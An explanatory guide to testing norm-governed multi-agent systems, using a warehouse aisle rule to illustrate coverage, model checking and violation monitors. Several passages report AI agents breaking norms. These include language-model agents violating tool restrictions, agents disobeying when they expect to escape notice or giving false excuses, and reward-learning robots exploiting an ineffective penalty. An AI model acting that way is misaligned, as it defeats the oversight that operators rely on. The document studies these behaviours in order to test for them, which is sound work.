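# Testing norm-governed multi-agent systems in simulation

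## What a norm-governed system is and what a test of it must show

In a norm-governed multi-agent system, several autonomous programs, called agents, work in a shared environment under norms that they can break. Each agent has its own goals and carries out tasks without a person directing every step. Agents include automated traders in an online market, robots on a warehouse floor, and copies of a language model that split a job among themselves. Norms are standards that require behaviour in a group (obligations), forbid it (prohibitions) or permit it (permissions). Much of the literature calls these systems normative multi-agent systems.

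It makes sense to try such a system in a simulation before trusting it with real goods or real customers. A simulation is a program that stands in for the environment and lets the agents act as often as the tester likes. A run is one execution from a starting state to an end. The definition of a norm determines what a tester should look for in a run.

Norms differ from most other constraints on a program because agents can violate them. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) compares a constraint that no agent could break to a law of physics. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that the word "norm" is useless if it covers every requirement on a piece of software. An early definition, in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006), requires the system to represent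 norms explicitly, let agents decide whether to follow them, and specify how far agents may change them.

### The parts of a norm

In an invented warehouse, twenty robots share a narrow aisle. A robot that enters the aisle must leave it within ten steps, where a step is one tick of the simulation's clock. A robot that stays longer loses its priority for fifty steps, during which it must give way at the entrance to any waiting robot that still has priority.

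*Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (Viana, Lucena and Alencar, 2021) lists seven properties of a norm. For the warehouse norm, they are as follows.

| Property | What it settles | In the warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addressee | which agents or roles have to fulfil the norm | any of the twenty robots |
| Deontic concept | obligation, permission or prohibition | obligation |
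| State | what the norm regulates | being out of the aisle |
| Activation | when the norm starts to apply | the robot enters the aisle |
| Expiration | when it stops applying | the robot has left |
| Punishments | what follows a violation | no priority for fifty steps |
| Rewards | what follows compliance | nothing |

The ten-step limit has no row of its own, and it is easy to confuse with expiration. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two in a programming language for norms. An obligation in this language has a goal, a deadline and a maintenance condition. It ends as fulfilled if the agent reaches the goal before the deadline, and as unfulfilled if the deadline comes first. If the maintenance condition becomes false before either happens, the obligation becomes inactive, and the agent has neither complied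 with it nor violated it. For example, if the maintenance condition is "the floor is open" and a fire alarm shuts the warehouse while a robot is in the aisle, the robot may stay there for a hundred steps without a violation. A tester who counts every long stay as a violation will count too many.

A sanction is a response to a violation or to compliance, such as a fine, exclusion, disapproval or a reward, and someone or something has to carry it out. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an agent called Alice has three seconds to bring about a certain state. If she misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine. If one further condition holds, a second norm then obliges another agent, Bob, to apply the fine within two seconds, and the penalty for failing is removal from the system. The fine can therefore exist in the program's records without being applied to Alice,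 and a test that checks only the records will miss this.

### Regimentation and enforcement

A designer can make a norm effective by regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation builds the norm into the environment or the agents so that violation is impossible. Enforcement leaves violation possible and applies sanctions when it occurs. Noriega and colleagues, who credit the distinction to Jones and Sergot, call enforcement "regulation".

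Railways use both regimentation and enforcement. A chapter in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) contrasts a fenced platform, whose door opens only with a valid ticket, with a train that anyone can board but where an inspector may check tickets. Even the fence is imperfect regimentation, since a determined passenger could break it. Obligations are harder to regiment than prohibitions, because a barrier can stop an act but cannot make an autonomous agent perform one. Grossi and colleagues give the duty to return a library book within two weeks as an example of a norm that no one can regiment.

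Where a designer has the choice, the usual view is that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and efficient. A similar view about sanctions is that a very harsh one leaves an agent that has already violated the norm with little reason to behave afterwards. Both views are plausible, but Grossi and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied such assumptions formally.

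The choice changes what there is to test. If a floor controller takes over a robot's motors and drives it out of the aisle in time, there will be no violations however badly the robots' own programs are written, so the tester learns only about the controller. Enforcement leaves more to test: the monitor (the component that decides from observed events whether a violation has occurred), the sanction, and how the agents respond. Yan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of enforcer: a single authority, a subset of agents that police the rest, and agents that enforce the norm on themselves.

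### The life cycle of a norm

The aisle norm begins when an engineer writes it down. Other norms begin differently, and *Simulation and NorMAS*, a 2013 survey chapter by Balke, Cranefield and colleagues, uses a five-phase life cycle to cover them all.

A norm may be created by a designer, by a leader among the agents, or by a "norm entrepreneur", an agent without special authority that proposes a norm it thinks good for the group. A human example is Henry Dunant, the founder of the Red Cross, who promoted the norm of treating wounded soldiers as neutrals. When nobody has announced a norm, agents have to identify it from what others do and what they punish, and two agents that have seen different events may infer different norms. Norms spread from leaders to followers, from parents to offspring, or between peers. Enforcement sustains a norm and also helps to spread it, since an agent that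 sees a punishment may learn the norm from it.

Emergence means that a norm arises from the agents' own interactions, without a designer imposing it. Balke and colleagues say that a norm has emerged when a considerable proportion of the society follows it and most agents recognise this. The required proportion has ranged from 35 to 100 per cent across studies, so two groups could disagree about whether a norm emerged in the same data. Some accounts add phases. In the one Yan and colleagues follow, agents also internalise norms, by using them in their own decisions, and eventually forget them.

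From older sociological work and from a 2007 seminar, Balke and colleagues also derive six choices that anyone who builds a simulation with norms has to make:

- how agents communicate norms to one another, or receive them from the designer;
- how an agent deliberates on whether to follow a norm;
- how the system detects violations and compliance;
- how it applies positive and negative sanctions;
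- how agents detect that a norm exists;
- whether anyone can modify a norm, and if so who, which norms, and under what circumstances.

For the warehouse, the answers might be simple: the norm is in every robot's program, sensors at the two ends of the aisle time each stay, the scheduler withdraws priority, and only the site engineer can change the limit. But the robots may still differ in how they decide whether to comply. One may follow a fixed rule, while another has learned from rewards and overstays when that earns more reward. A test result applies to the particular combination of choices that produced it, so Balke and colleagues want simulation platforms that let a researcher swap one mechanism for another, such as reputation for punishment, keep the rest the same, and compare the results.

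### Where the field came from

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, supplied the formal language. Computer scientists took an interest in it because ordinary specifications mostly just ruled out illegal behaviour, and so could not state what should happen when it occurred anyway. Meyer and Wieringa pointed out this limitation in 1993, in a passage that Boella and colleagues quote.

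Electronic institutions came from a more practical need. They are software environments, such as online auction houses, in which programs with different owners interact under fixed roles and conventions. Their builders at first relied on regimentation, and *Ubi Lex Ibi Poena* then offered a theory of how to design enforcement for them. Social simulation contributed the interest in how norms arise. In 1986 Robert Axelrod modelled norms as strategies that agents inherit from successful predecessors, and studied metanorms, under which agents punish those who fail to punish violators.

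Researchers from these lines of work met at a symposium in Hatfield, England, in 2005, and then at seminars in Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, in 2007, 2009 and 2012. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues, 2015) reports a further seminar. By 2007 the participants had shifted their emphasis from how to represent norms to the mechanisms by which agents create, communicate, detect, modify and enforce them.

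Populations of language-model agents have since revived interest in the subject. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts a classic rule, under which an agent that enters a park is obliged to pay a fee, with an instruction in a model's prompt. A reasoning engine can process the rule directly, whereas the instruction acts only through a model that training has already biased towards some conduct and against other conduct. Prompting spares the designer from encoding norms in logic by hand, an advantage that *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) stresses, but nobody can tell from a prompt what the agent will do.

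Some of the new experiments would have been familiar to the researchers at Dagstuhl. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents receive the norms in their prompts and compete for a limited total reward, for instance by trying to win users' preference. Agents can report one another, and in the simplest version the system removes every reported agent, which then earns nothing more. Other work studies unstated norms. Liu and Nalisnick (2026), in *Reading the Room*, argue that human norms are too many, too changeable and too arbitrary for a model to rely on what it absorbed in training. Their baseline agents failed to learn a community's norms even when doing so would have made their answers more accurate. *NormGym* (2026), which presents a simulated environment built for the same kind of question, also reports that current agents learn poorly from watching others. Agents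 can also know about norms and fail to act on them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2024, on models now well out of date, in which agents browsing the web had violation rates above 40 per cent and language models did significantly better outside the agent setting.

### Four questions for a test

"We tested the system and it respects its norms" could be an answer to any of these questions:

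- Does the software implement the norms as written?
- Does an agent comply with them?
- Does the group reach the outcome the norms are for?
- Does the simulation represent the real setting?

Verification means checking that a system or simulation does what its specification says, and it deals with the question of implementation. Validation means checking that a system or simulation is adequate for the real purpose or setting it stands for. Asking whether the aisle norm keeps goods moving is validation of the norm, and asking whether the simulated aisle behaves like the real one is validation of the simulation. Compliance is a matter of what an agent does, which the tester measures in runs. (In the older literature "norm verification" often has a narrower sense: a check, before any run, that a set of norms has some property such as freedom from conflicts.)

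In the warehouse, the answers can easily differ. Suppose the aisle admits one robot at a time, robots queue in order of arrival, and all twenty always have work there. Suppose also that the software times every stay correctly and withdraws priority for exactly fifty steps. A robot that overstays rejoins the queue behind nineteen others. At ten steps each, it reaches the entrance again after about 190 steps, well after its penalty has expired. The penalty therefore has no effect, and a robot that learns from rewards will discover this. With only four robots at work, it would return to the entrance after about thirty steps and still have to give way. The norm is implemented correctly in both cases, but it gives robots a reason to comply only when few of them are working.

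Now suppose that every robot complies anyway, and that a job takes three steps to drive in, six to load and three to drive out, twelve in all. A compliant robot has to stop loading after four steps, leave, queue again and return to finish the remaining two. Its two visits take ten steps and eight, so the job occupies the aisle for eighteen steps instead of twelve. Over 360 steps the aisle serves twenty jobs, when it could have served thirty without the norm. Measured compliance would be perfect even as the queue outside grew.

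Noriega and colleagues recognise that agents may comply even when the system would do better if they did not. They treat violations partly as a sign that the norm may need changing. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) likewise observes that a badly designed norm may miss its objective, or reach it while restricting the agents more than necessary, and studies how to derive better norms from records of the system's behaviour. In the warehouse, the obvious repair is to relax the limit from ten steps to twelve. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) treats relaxing and strengthening as two basic ways to revise a norm while a system is running.

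The outcome may also not require full compliance. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge ask which agents' compliance is necessary or sufficient for a set of norms to be effective, and what proportion of the population has to comply (summarised in Boella, Noriega and colleagues, 2009, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*). An average compliance rate doesn't show how much harm the violations do, since a single robot that parks in the aisle can stop all the others, whereas a dozen that each overstay by one step may do little harm.

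These calculations don't show whether the real warehouse would behave the same way. The simulated robots always take exactly three steps to drive in, but real ones might slow down behind a dropped pallet or wait for a sensor that is slow to register their exit. A twelve-step limit that worked in every simulated run would then produce frequent violations. Balke and colleagues list the validation of simulation results among the unsolved methodological problems in studying norms by simulation.

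## Why these systems are hard to test

Even a single agent without norms is hard to test. Many agents with programmed rules follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI program consists of beliefs (the agent's data about the world), goals, and a library of plans for reaching those goals. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated how many different ways such a program can run. Readers can repeat the count by hand for a small program.

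### Counting the paths of one agent

A plan consists of the goal it serves, the condition under which it applies, and a sequence of steps. Each step is either an action or a smaller goal with plans of its own. To pursue a goal, the agent picks one of the applicable plans and works through its steps. If a step fails, the plan fails, and the agent tries an applicable plan it has not yet tried. The goal fails only when no such plan is left. BDI platforms usually handle failure this way, though some leave the response to the programmer.

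A goal-plan tree is a diagram of the whole program. Each goal branches into alternative plans, any one of which can achieve it, and each plan branches into steps that must all succeed.

Say a warehouse robot has the goal of fetching a crate, and the engineer has relaxed the aisle limit to twelve steps, so that one visit is long enough. The robot has two plans:

- the aisle plan: drive in, load the crate, drive out;
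- the lift plan: order the crate from an overhead lift by radio, then collect it at the hatch.

A path is one possible sequence of actions, each marked as a success or a failure. Without failure handling, a plan stops when an action fails, so the aisle plan has one successful path and three failing ones, one for each action that can fail. The lift plan has one successful path and two failing ones. Together the two plans have seven paths, two successful and five failing.

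With failure handling, a robot whose plan fails goes on to the other plan:

| Course of events | Successful paths | Failing paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The aisle plan works at once | 1 | 0 |
| The lift plan works at once | 1 | 0 |
| The aisle plan fails (3 ways), then the robot tries the lift plan | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| The lift plan fails (2 ways), then the robot tries the aisle plan | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
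| Total | 7 | 12 |

The total is now nineteen. Winikoff and Cranefield, whose own example has the same structure, point out that a successful path need not be correct, since a traffic controller can reach its goal by turning every light at a junction green. If loading fails after nine steps, the robot is still in the aisle when it switches to the lift plan. If it waits there for the lift to bring the crate down, it will probably overstay and break the norm, but the path still counts as a success because the robot gets its crate. The lift plan is harmless when the robot starts it from outside the aisle.

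For larger programs there are formulas. Suppose a goal has *j* plans, each of which can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways. With failure handling, the goal can fail in *j*! × *f*^*j* ways, because every plan has to fail and the agent may try them in any order. It can succeed in

*s* × [*j* + *j*(*j* − 1)*f* + *j*(*j* − 1)(*j* − 2)*f*² + … + *j*! × *f*^(*j* − 1)]

ways, where the first term covers success at the first attempt, the second covers success after one failed plan, and so on. A plan with several smaller goals multiplies their counts together, and the product then enters the formula for the goal above. The numbers therefore grow very quickly with the depth of the tree.

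The smallest program in Winikoff and Cranefield's main comparison has 21 goals, two plans for each, and 62 actions. Adding failure handling increases its paths from 128 successful and 614 failing to about 6.33 × 10^12 successful and 1.82 × 10^13 failing. At a thousand runs a second, a simulation would need more than seven hundred years to take each path once. By comparison, a procedural program of 62 statements, made only of sequences and if-else choices, has at most about 7 × 10^9 paths.

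These trees are perfectly regular, unlike real programs, so Winikoff and Cranefield also counted the paths of a business workflow with 57 goals at the car maker Daimler. Even assuming only one action in each plan, they found about 9.7 × 10^11 successful paths and 6.3 × 10^11 failing ones.

Failure handling also makes it harder to observe the paths that testers most want to see. In a tree three levels deep, with three plans for each goal and three smaller goals in each plan, if each action has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the main goal fails 72 per cent of the time without failure handling and 0.81 per cent of the time with it. This makes the warehouse more reliable, but ordinary runs will seldom reach the failing paths, even though they outnumber the successful ones.

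### Does every path need a test?

Most testers of ordinary software don't try to cover every path. They use a weaker coverage criterion, a rule for deciding when a set of tests is large enough. Branch coverage requires the tests to take every branch in the program at least once, but not every combination of branches. Winikoff (2016), in *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, applied branch coverage to the 62-action program and found that 78 tests would be enough, which would take a morning rather than the seven centuries needed to cover every path. A procedural program of equal size would need 62 tests.

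The crate-fetching robot shows how tests can cover every branch but miss an important path. Nine tests cover all its branches. In two of them, the chosen plan works at once. Three more can cover the three ways the aisle plan can fail, each paired with a different outcome of the lift plan that follows. The other four cover the cases where the robot tries the lift plan first and it fails. The tester is free to choose the pairings, so the lift plan might succeed only in a test where the robot never managed to drive into the aisle. The tests would then miss the path on which loading fails and the robot gets its crate from the lift after waiting for it in the aisle.

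Winikoff calls branch coverage a minimum for two reasons. The first is that textbooks regard it as the least a tester should do for any software. The second is specific to agents, which act in an environment that keeps the effects of their earlier actions. The same plan may therefore behave differently when the agent tries it first than when it tries it after a failed attempt. If this history matters, covering all paths may be a more suitable standard, even if it is impractical.

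A year later, *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) gave a higher count of 141 tests for the same program. It also made the comparison fairer by allowing the procedural programs to have exception handlers, which are code that runs when a statement fails. The last column below assumes that about 1 per cent of statements are exception handlers, in line with studies of real code.

| Actions in the BDI program | All paths | Branch tests (2016) | Branch tests (2017) | Procedural program, no exception handlers | Procedural program, with exception handlers |
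| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62 | 2.5 × 10^13 | 78 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 363 | 3.6 × 10^107 | 2,961 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 9.1 × 10^157 | 808 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |

The evidence that agents are harder to test is strong for paths but rather mixed for branches. BDI programs usually need more tests than procedural ones to cover every branch, but the program with 776 actions needs fewer once the procedural program has exception handlers. Neither count is quite right for norms. Most of the 2.5 × 10^13 paths differ in ways that have nothing to do with the aisle, and a tester who knows the norm can pick out the part of the history that matters, such as where the robot is standing when it changes plans. This reduces the number of tests, but only for norms whose relevant history someone has identified.

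Coverage criteria can still apply to the structure around agents built on language models, even though these agents have no plan library whose plans can be counted. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) represents a system of such agents as a graph that records which tools each agent may use, which it must not use, and which other agents it may hand work to. In a small airline example, a triage agent passes each customer to an agent for general questions or to one for seat bookings, and only the booking agent may change a seat.

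In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's scheme, a test covers a prohibition only if it produces evidence that the agent came up against it, such as a refusal or a blocked attempt. Suppose a triage agent is forbidden to change seats. If a customer asks about baggage and the agent doesn't change a seat, the run gives no evidence about the prohibition. The tester has to write a request that could lead the agent to change the seat itself. Across ten workflows, Kahani and Bagherzadeh's generated tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of 48 handovers, and found agents breaking a restriction in 23 of 248 cases. They note that full coverage would not show that a system is correct or safe.

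### From one robot to twenty

Twenty robots with just five actions each (forward, back, load, unload and wait) can combine their actions in 5^20 ways in a single step, or about 9.5 × 10^13. Over two steps, there are about 9.1 × 10^27 combinations.

Some of this is double counting, but the robots are not interchangeable. They can be in different places and carry different loads, and the aisle norm applies differently to a robot with a penalty than to one without. If the robots were interchangeable, only the number choosing each action would matter, and there are just 10,626 ways to divide twenty robots among five actions.

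The order of events also increases the number of possible runs. In the 62-action program, a run without failures takes thirteen actions. If two agents each take thirteen actions, one at a time and in any order relative to each other, their actions can be interleaved in 10,400,600 ways. Many of these orders will again have the same result, but if the aisle has room for only one robot, the result can depend heavily on which robot moved first.

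Testing each robot alone would avoid these numbers, but it would miss behaviour that exists only in the group. A lone robot never meets a queue, so losing priority has no effect on it and the test cannot show whether the penalty deters robots. The test also cannot show the throughput lost to a badly chosen limit, because no other robots are waiting outside. Winikoff and Cranefield make the same point about ant colony optimisation, in which many simple simulated ants search for good routes together. They note that testing one ant reveals little about whether the colony works.

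*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a video-making application built with language-model agents. A script writer, a voice actor and a graphic designer passed their work to a director, which was supposed to assemble the video and then end the session. The application also had a rule that no agent could speak twice in a row, so after producing the video the director could not take the next turn to end the session, and the system looped. The director's own instructions were correct, and a test of the director alone would not have included the turn-taking rule.

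Their tool, FLARE, looks for faults of this kind. A language model reads the source code and the agents' prompts, then writes down what each agent should do and in which orders the agents may interact. FLARE runs the application many times with altered inputs and settings, favouring changes that produce new behaviour. Two other model-based agents then check the logs for failures. FLARE found 56 previously unreported failures in sixteen open-source applications. It covered 96.9 per cent of the interactions between agents, while the methods Hui and colleagues compared it with covered 87.4 per cent.

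The percentage deserves some caution because its denominator is a model-generated list of possible interactions. The expected behaviour also comes from the application's own code and prompts, so FLARE could not check compliance with a norm that the developers never wrote down.

### A violation need not be a fault

In ordinary software testing, a run that departs from the specification reveals a fault. Norm-governed systems are harder to test because agents can violate norms on purpose and may be right to do so. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two driverless taxis that exceed a 50 km/h limit, one only to arrive sooner and the other because its passenger is having a medical emergency. A speed camera would record the same thing in both cases, but only the taxi without an emergency deserves a fine.

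Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four kinds of deliberate violation, each of which calls for a different response:

- direct disobedience, where the agent expects to escape notice or finds the sanction worth paying (apply the sanction);
- a justified exception, such as the medical emergency (waive the sanction);
- civil disobedience, where the agent violates the norm openly in order to get it changed (apply the sanction, but record the act as a reason to review the norm);
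- trolling, where the agent wants to be seen breaking the norm and has no further reason (apply the sanction and leave the act out of any review).

This complicates the test oracle, the means of deciding whether the outcome of a run counts as correct. An oracle based only on behaviour cannot distinguish the two taxis. Slavkovik and colleagues assume that agents can give reasons for what they did, though their proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. An agent could give a false reason, but in a simulation, unlike on a real street, the tester decides whether there is an emergency and can check the taxi's reason against the facts. A sensible set of tests would include runs in which the taxi has no emergency but would gain by claiming one.

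Norms can also conflict. Suppose a second norm forbids robots to move while a person stands in front of them, and a worker steps into the aisle when a robot has one step left. The robot must break either the aisle norm by staying or the safety norm by moving. A tester who counts every violation as a failure will fail the robot whatever it does. A fair verdict depends on which norm has priority, and the people who wrote the norms may never have decided this.

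Some norms are impossible to fulfil even without a conflict. For example, a designer can use Moise+, a language for describing an organisation of agents through its roles, its goals, and the permissions and obligations that link them, to oblige a role to take on a task without checking that agents in that role have a plan they can carry out. *CPN4M* (Gonçalves, Machado and colleagues, 2022) converts the Moise+ description into a Petri net, a kind of diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur, and derives test cases from the routes through it. The tests look for faults in the organisation's rules, which work on the individual agents would not repair.

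When a norm changes, some of the old evidence no longer applies. After the engineer relaxed the limit from ten steps to twelve, a tester could spend a few minutes reclassifying every eleven-step stay in the recorded runs as compliant. But some robots in those runs left early because of the ten-step limit. Under the new limit they might stay longer and the queue might look quite different, so the tester needs new runs.

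Open systems, which agents from outside can join, are even harder to test. Gonçalves and colleagues, following an earlier scheme, list five levels of testing for multi-agent systems: the pieces of an agent, the whole agent, the communication between agents, the society, and the finished system in its real setting. Openness belongs to the society level, and testers cannot deal with it by inspecting the agents in advance. If another company's robots may use the aisle next month, no one on site has seen their programs. *Formal Frameworks for Verifying Normative Multi-agent Systems* (2016) points out that one cannot assume agents in an open system comply with the norms or are even aware of them. If each of twenty robots either complies or doesn't, there are 2^20, or about a million, patterns of compliance, not counting the different ways of not complying.

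Finally, people may disagree about what counts as a good outcome for the group. One time limit might let the robots finish thirty jobs in an hour but leave one of them waiting outside throughout, while another might let them finish twenty-eight with no long waits. The site manager might prefer the first, but the firm that owns the waiting robot won't. More runs would measure both outcomes more precisely but wouldn't settle which is better, so somebody has to choose the measure before the test begins.

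### Why not prove it instead?

When a system has too many paths to run them all, an alternative to sampling runs is to prove that the system has the properties it should. The usual technique is model checking. A model checker is a program that takes a model of the system, made up of states and the transitions between them, and a property written in a formal language. It checks whether every possible run of the model has that property. If some run does not, the checker can usually produce it as a counterexample.

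Take two robots, A and B, and an aisle with room for one. The model has four states: the aisle is empty, A is inside, B is inside, or both are inside. At each step, one robot enters or leaves, or nothing changes. The property is that both robots are never inside together. In linear temporal logic, a language for describing what happens over time, it is

G ¬(A ∧ B),

where G means "always", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and A and B stand for "A is inside" and "B is inside". Without any norm the property fails. From an empty aisle, A enters, then B enters, and the checker has a counterexample.

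A norm could forbid a robot to enter an occupied aisle. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) surveys ways of checking whether a system reaches its objective once norms are in force. Regimentation removes parts of the model, here the two transitions that lead to "both inside", so no run can reach that state and the property holds. A sanction leaves the transitions in place and marks the state they lead to. The robots can still end up inside together, so the original property fails, but a weaker one holds: they cannot do so without incurring the sanction.

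This is a much stronger result than a simulation could give. It covers runs of every length, including infinite ones, because the checker examines four states and the transitions between them instead of following one run after another. A large number of paths is not by itself an obstacle, since many paths pass through the same states. Checking can also reveal something the designer overlooked. In the regimented model, the aisle may never become empty again, because A can enter and stay forever. The ban on entering an occupied aisle therefore needs to be combined with a limit on how long an agent may stay there.

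The number of states is the main difficulty. For linear temporal logic, Alechina and colleagues give a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the model, though exponentially with the length of the formula. But the model itself grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of twenty robots is either inside or outside, there are 2^20 states, about a million, which a computer can handle. If the model also has to record how many of the fifty penalty steps each robot still has to serve, each robot has 102 possible conditions and the model has 102^20 states, or about 1.5 × 10^40. Many of these can never occur, and model checkers can treat large groups of states together, so the actual work is less than this number suggests. Even so, Winikoff and Cranefield judged in 2014 that model checking of agent programs was still limited to quite small systems.

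Unknown agents limit a proof in a different way. The example assumed nothing about how A and B choose their moves, so the result would hold for any pair of robots, including another company's. But it depended on regimentation, which makes violations impossible. If the norm relies on sanctions, the model has to allow violations, and the proof doesn't show how often they will happen. Knobbout and Dastani, in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, developed a logic for working out what agents can bring about under different assumptions about compliance. For the warehouse, such a result might be that goods keep moving as long as a certain fifteen robots comply. Testing would still be needed to find out whether those fifteen comply.

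Robots that learn from rewards are harder to model than BDI programs. Someone can translate a BDI program's plan library into a model, but a learned policy (the rule by which the robot chooses its actions) is often a neural network that turns an enormous range of sensor readings into actions. Leaving the network out of the model and allowing every action brings back the problem of unknown agents. Including it makes the model far larger, and a proof may no longer hold after further training changes the network.

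Much of the recent work on agents built on language models proves or checks something narrower than the behaviour of the whole system. *TraceFix* (2026) uses counterexamples from TLA+, a formal specification language, to repair the protocols by which agents coordinate. A correct protocol can rule out deadlock, in which every agent waits for another, but an agent can follow the protocol and still lie. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) replaces full model checking with a lighter method that checks each message against fixed conditions while the agents negotiate. This is practical in a live system, but it covers only the negotiations that take place.

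Another approach is to accept that such agents behave unpredictably and prove statements about probabilities. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), model checking is the most common algorithmic basis for verifying language-model agents, but their randomness breaks its classical assumptions. Probabilistic model checking can express statements such as "with probability at least 0.99, no robot enters an occupied aisle". However, proving one requires the probability of each action by each agent, and for a language model those probabilities have to come from observing its behavior.

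Small errors in the estimated probability of a norm violation matter. If the chance of a forbidden entry is one in a thousand at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one in a thousand steps is 63 per cent. If the chance at each step is one in ten thousand, the chance over the same thousand steps is under 10 per cent. Both results can be calculated from the per-step probability, but finding out which probability applies requires running the agents for tens of thousands of steps.

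## Turning a norm into a check the simulation can run

To count violations, a simulation needs a version of the norm that a program can evaluate. Under the aisle norm with its original limit, a robot that enters the aisle must leave it within ten steps. Before writing any code, a tester has to decide whether a robot with only its front wheels over the line has entered, and what happens when a fallen pallet blocks the exit, because the norm doesn't specify either.

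### Events, deadline and exceptions

The 2018 survey by Alechina, Dastani and Logan classifies norms by whether they concern a state, an action or a course of behaviour. A limit of eight people in a lift concerns a state, so one snapshot is enough to check it. A ban on more than three schoolchildren entering a shop together concerns an action. The aisle norm concerns a course of behaviour. A snapshot of a robot in the aisle doesn't show whether it has been there for two steps or twenty, so the check has to record when the robot entered.

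The norm's words must also refer to something in the simulation. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, call this grounding. In their football example, children in a meadow can ground the goalposts in two trees and the goalkeeper role in a boy called Tom, while a robot competition grounds the same rules in other objects and players. In the warehouse, "robot" could refer to twenty ID numbers and "aisle" to a rectangle on the floor plan. A robot enters the aisle at the first step when any part of it is inside the rectangle, and leaves at the first later step when no part is. Its stay is the difference between the two step numbers. A real warehouse with light sensors would need a different grounding, but the norm could stay the same.

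Exceptions need the same precision. If a blocked exit cancelled the obligation, a robot whose exit was blocked for a single step could park in the aisle all day. The check should instead stop the clock while the exit is blocked and restart it afterwards. The obligation can lapse if the robot breaks down, because the robot can no longer change its position. The check should rely on the simulator's record of the breakdown, not the robot's own report.

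### A formula and a state machine

Without exceptions, the norm is short in temporal logic:

G (enter → F[0,10] out)

G means "always", as before, the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,10] means "at some point within the next ten steps". This is easy to read, but it refers to the future, so a monitor may have to wait ten steps for a verdict. A monitor that runs alongside the simulation can use a formula about the past instead. With the exceptions included, a robot is in violation at any step where the following is true:

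due ∧ ((¬out ∧ ¬broken) S enter)

Here "due" means that the robot's clock has reached ten. The clock starts at zero when the robot enters the aisle and counts only steps when the exit is clear. S means "since", and the part of the formula that uses it is true when the robot entered at some earlier step and has been in the aisle, and not broken down, at every step since then.

The same norm can be written as a small state machine for each robot. At every step after entry, the machine first advances the clock if the exit is clear, and then applies one of these rules:

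| Current state | Event | Next state | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | the robot enters | Counting, clock at 0 | nothing |
| Counting | the robot is out | Idle | complied |
| Counting | the robot breaks down | Idle | lapsed |
| Counting | the clock reaches 10 with the robot still inside | Overdue | violated |
| Overdue | the robot is out | Idle | final clock reading |

Four stays are enough to exercise every rule:

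| Robot | Enters | Leaves | Other events | Last clock reading | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | step 2 | step 11 | none | 9 | complied |
| R2 | step 20 | step 33 | none | 13 | violated at step 30 |
| R3 | step 40 | step 53 | exit blocked from step 44 to step 48 | 8 | complied |
| R4 | step 60 | step 95, under tow | breaks down at step 66 | 6 | lapsed |

The past-time formula gives the same result. For R2 it first becomes true at step 30, when the machine moves to "overdue". R3 spends thirteen steps in the aisle, but its clock never reaches ten. For R4 the part after "due" is false from step 66 onwards, so this stay can no longer produce a violation. The simpler formula, without exceptions, would have flagged R2, R3 and R4. Running the machine and the past-time formula on the same log is an easy way to find mistakes, especially with stays of exactly ten and eleven steps,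 where an off-by-one error would show. If a run ends while a robot is still inside with its clock at six, that stay has no verdict yet, and counting it as compliant would overstate the system's compliance.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, study norms that consist of a condition, an obligation or prohibition, and a deadline. Their monitor loops through the log once and stores only whether the norm is currently in force. They also show that repeating states in a log never changes the verdict on such a norm. Such a norm therefore cannot express a number of steps by itself, and the ten-step limit has to come from a clock that the simulation maintains, as it does here.

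One of their examples shows that the wording of a norm affects when a violation occurs. A car must not exceed 60 mph between positions 1 and 3 on a ring road, and it passes position 2 at 70. If the norm prohibits speeding at position 2, the violation occurs there. If it requires the car to have driven at 60 or less by the time it reaches position 3, the violation occurs only at position 3. The same drives violate both versions, but a sanction would come later under the second, which could matter for an agent that learns from sanctions.

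### From a verdict to a margin

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a robot that overstays by one step from one that overstays by a hundred, but a margin does. For the aisle, a simple margin is ten minus the clock reading when the robot leaves. R1 left after nine steps and scores 1, while R2 left after thirteen and scores −3. A margin of zero or more means the robot complied, and the size shows how close it came to the limit. Two versions of the robots' software might both have perfect compliance, one with margins around 5 and the other with margins around 0. The second could break the norm if the real robots are slightly slower than the simulated ones. A search for failures can also use margins, by looking for scenarios that lower them.

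Signal temporal logic extends this idea to whole formulas. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the gap to the car in front is at least 25 metres". Every formula then has a robustness value, built up by these rules:

- the value of an inequality is the amount by which it holds, or minus the amount by which it fails;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger;
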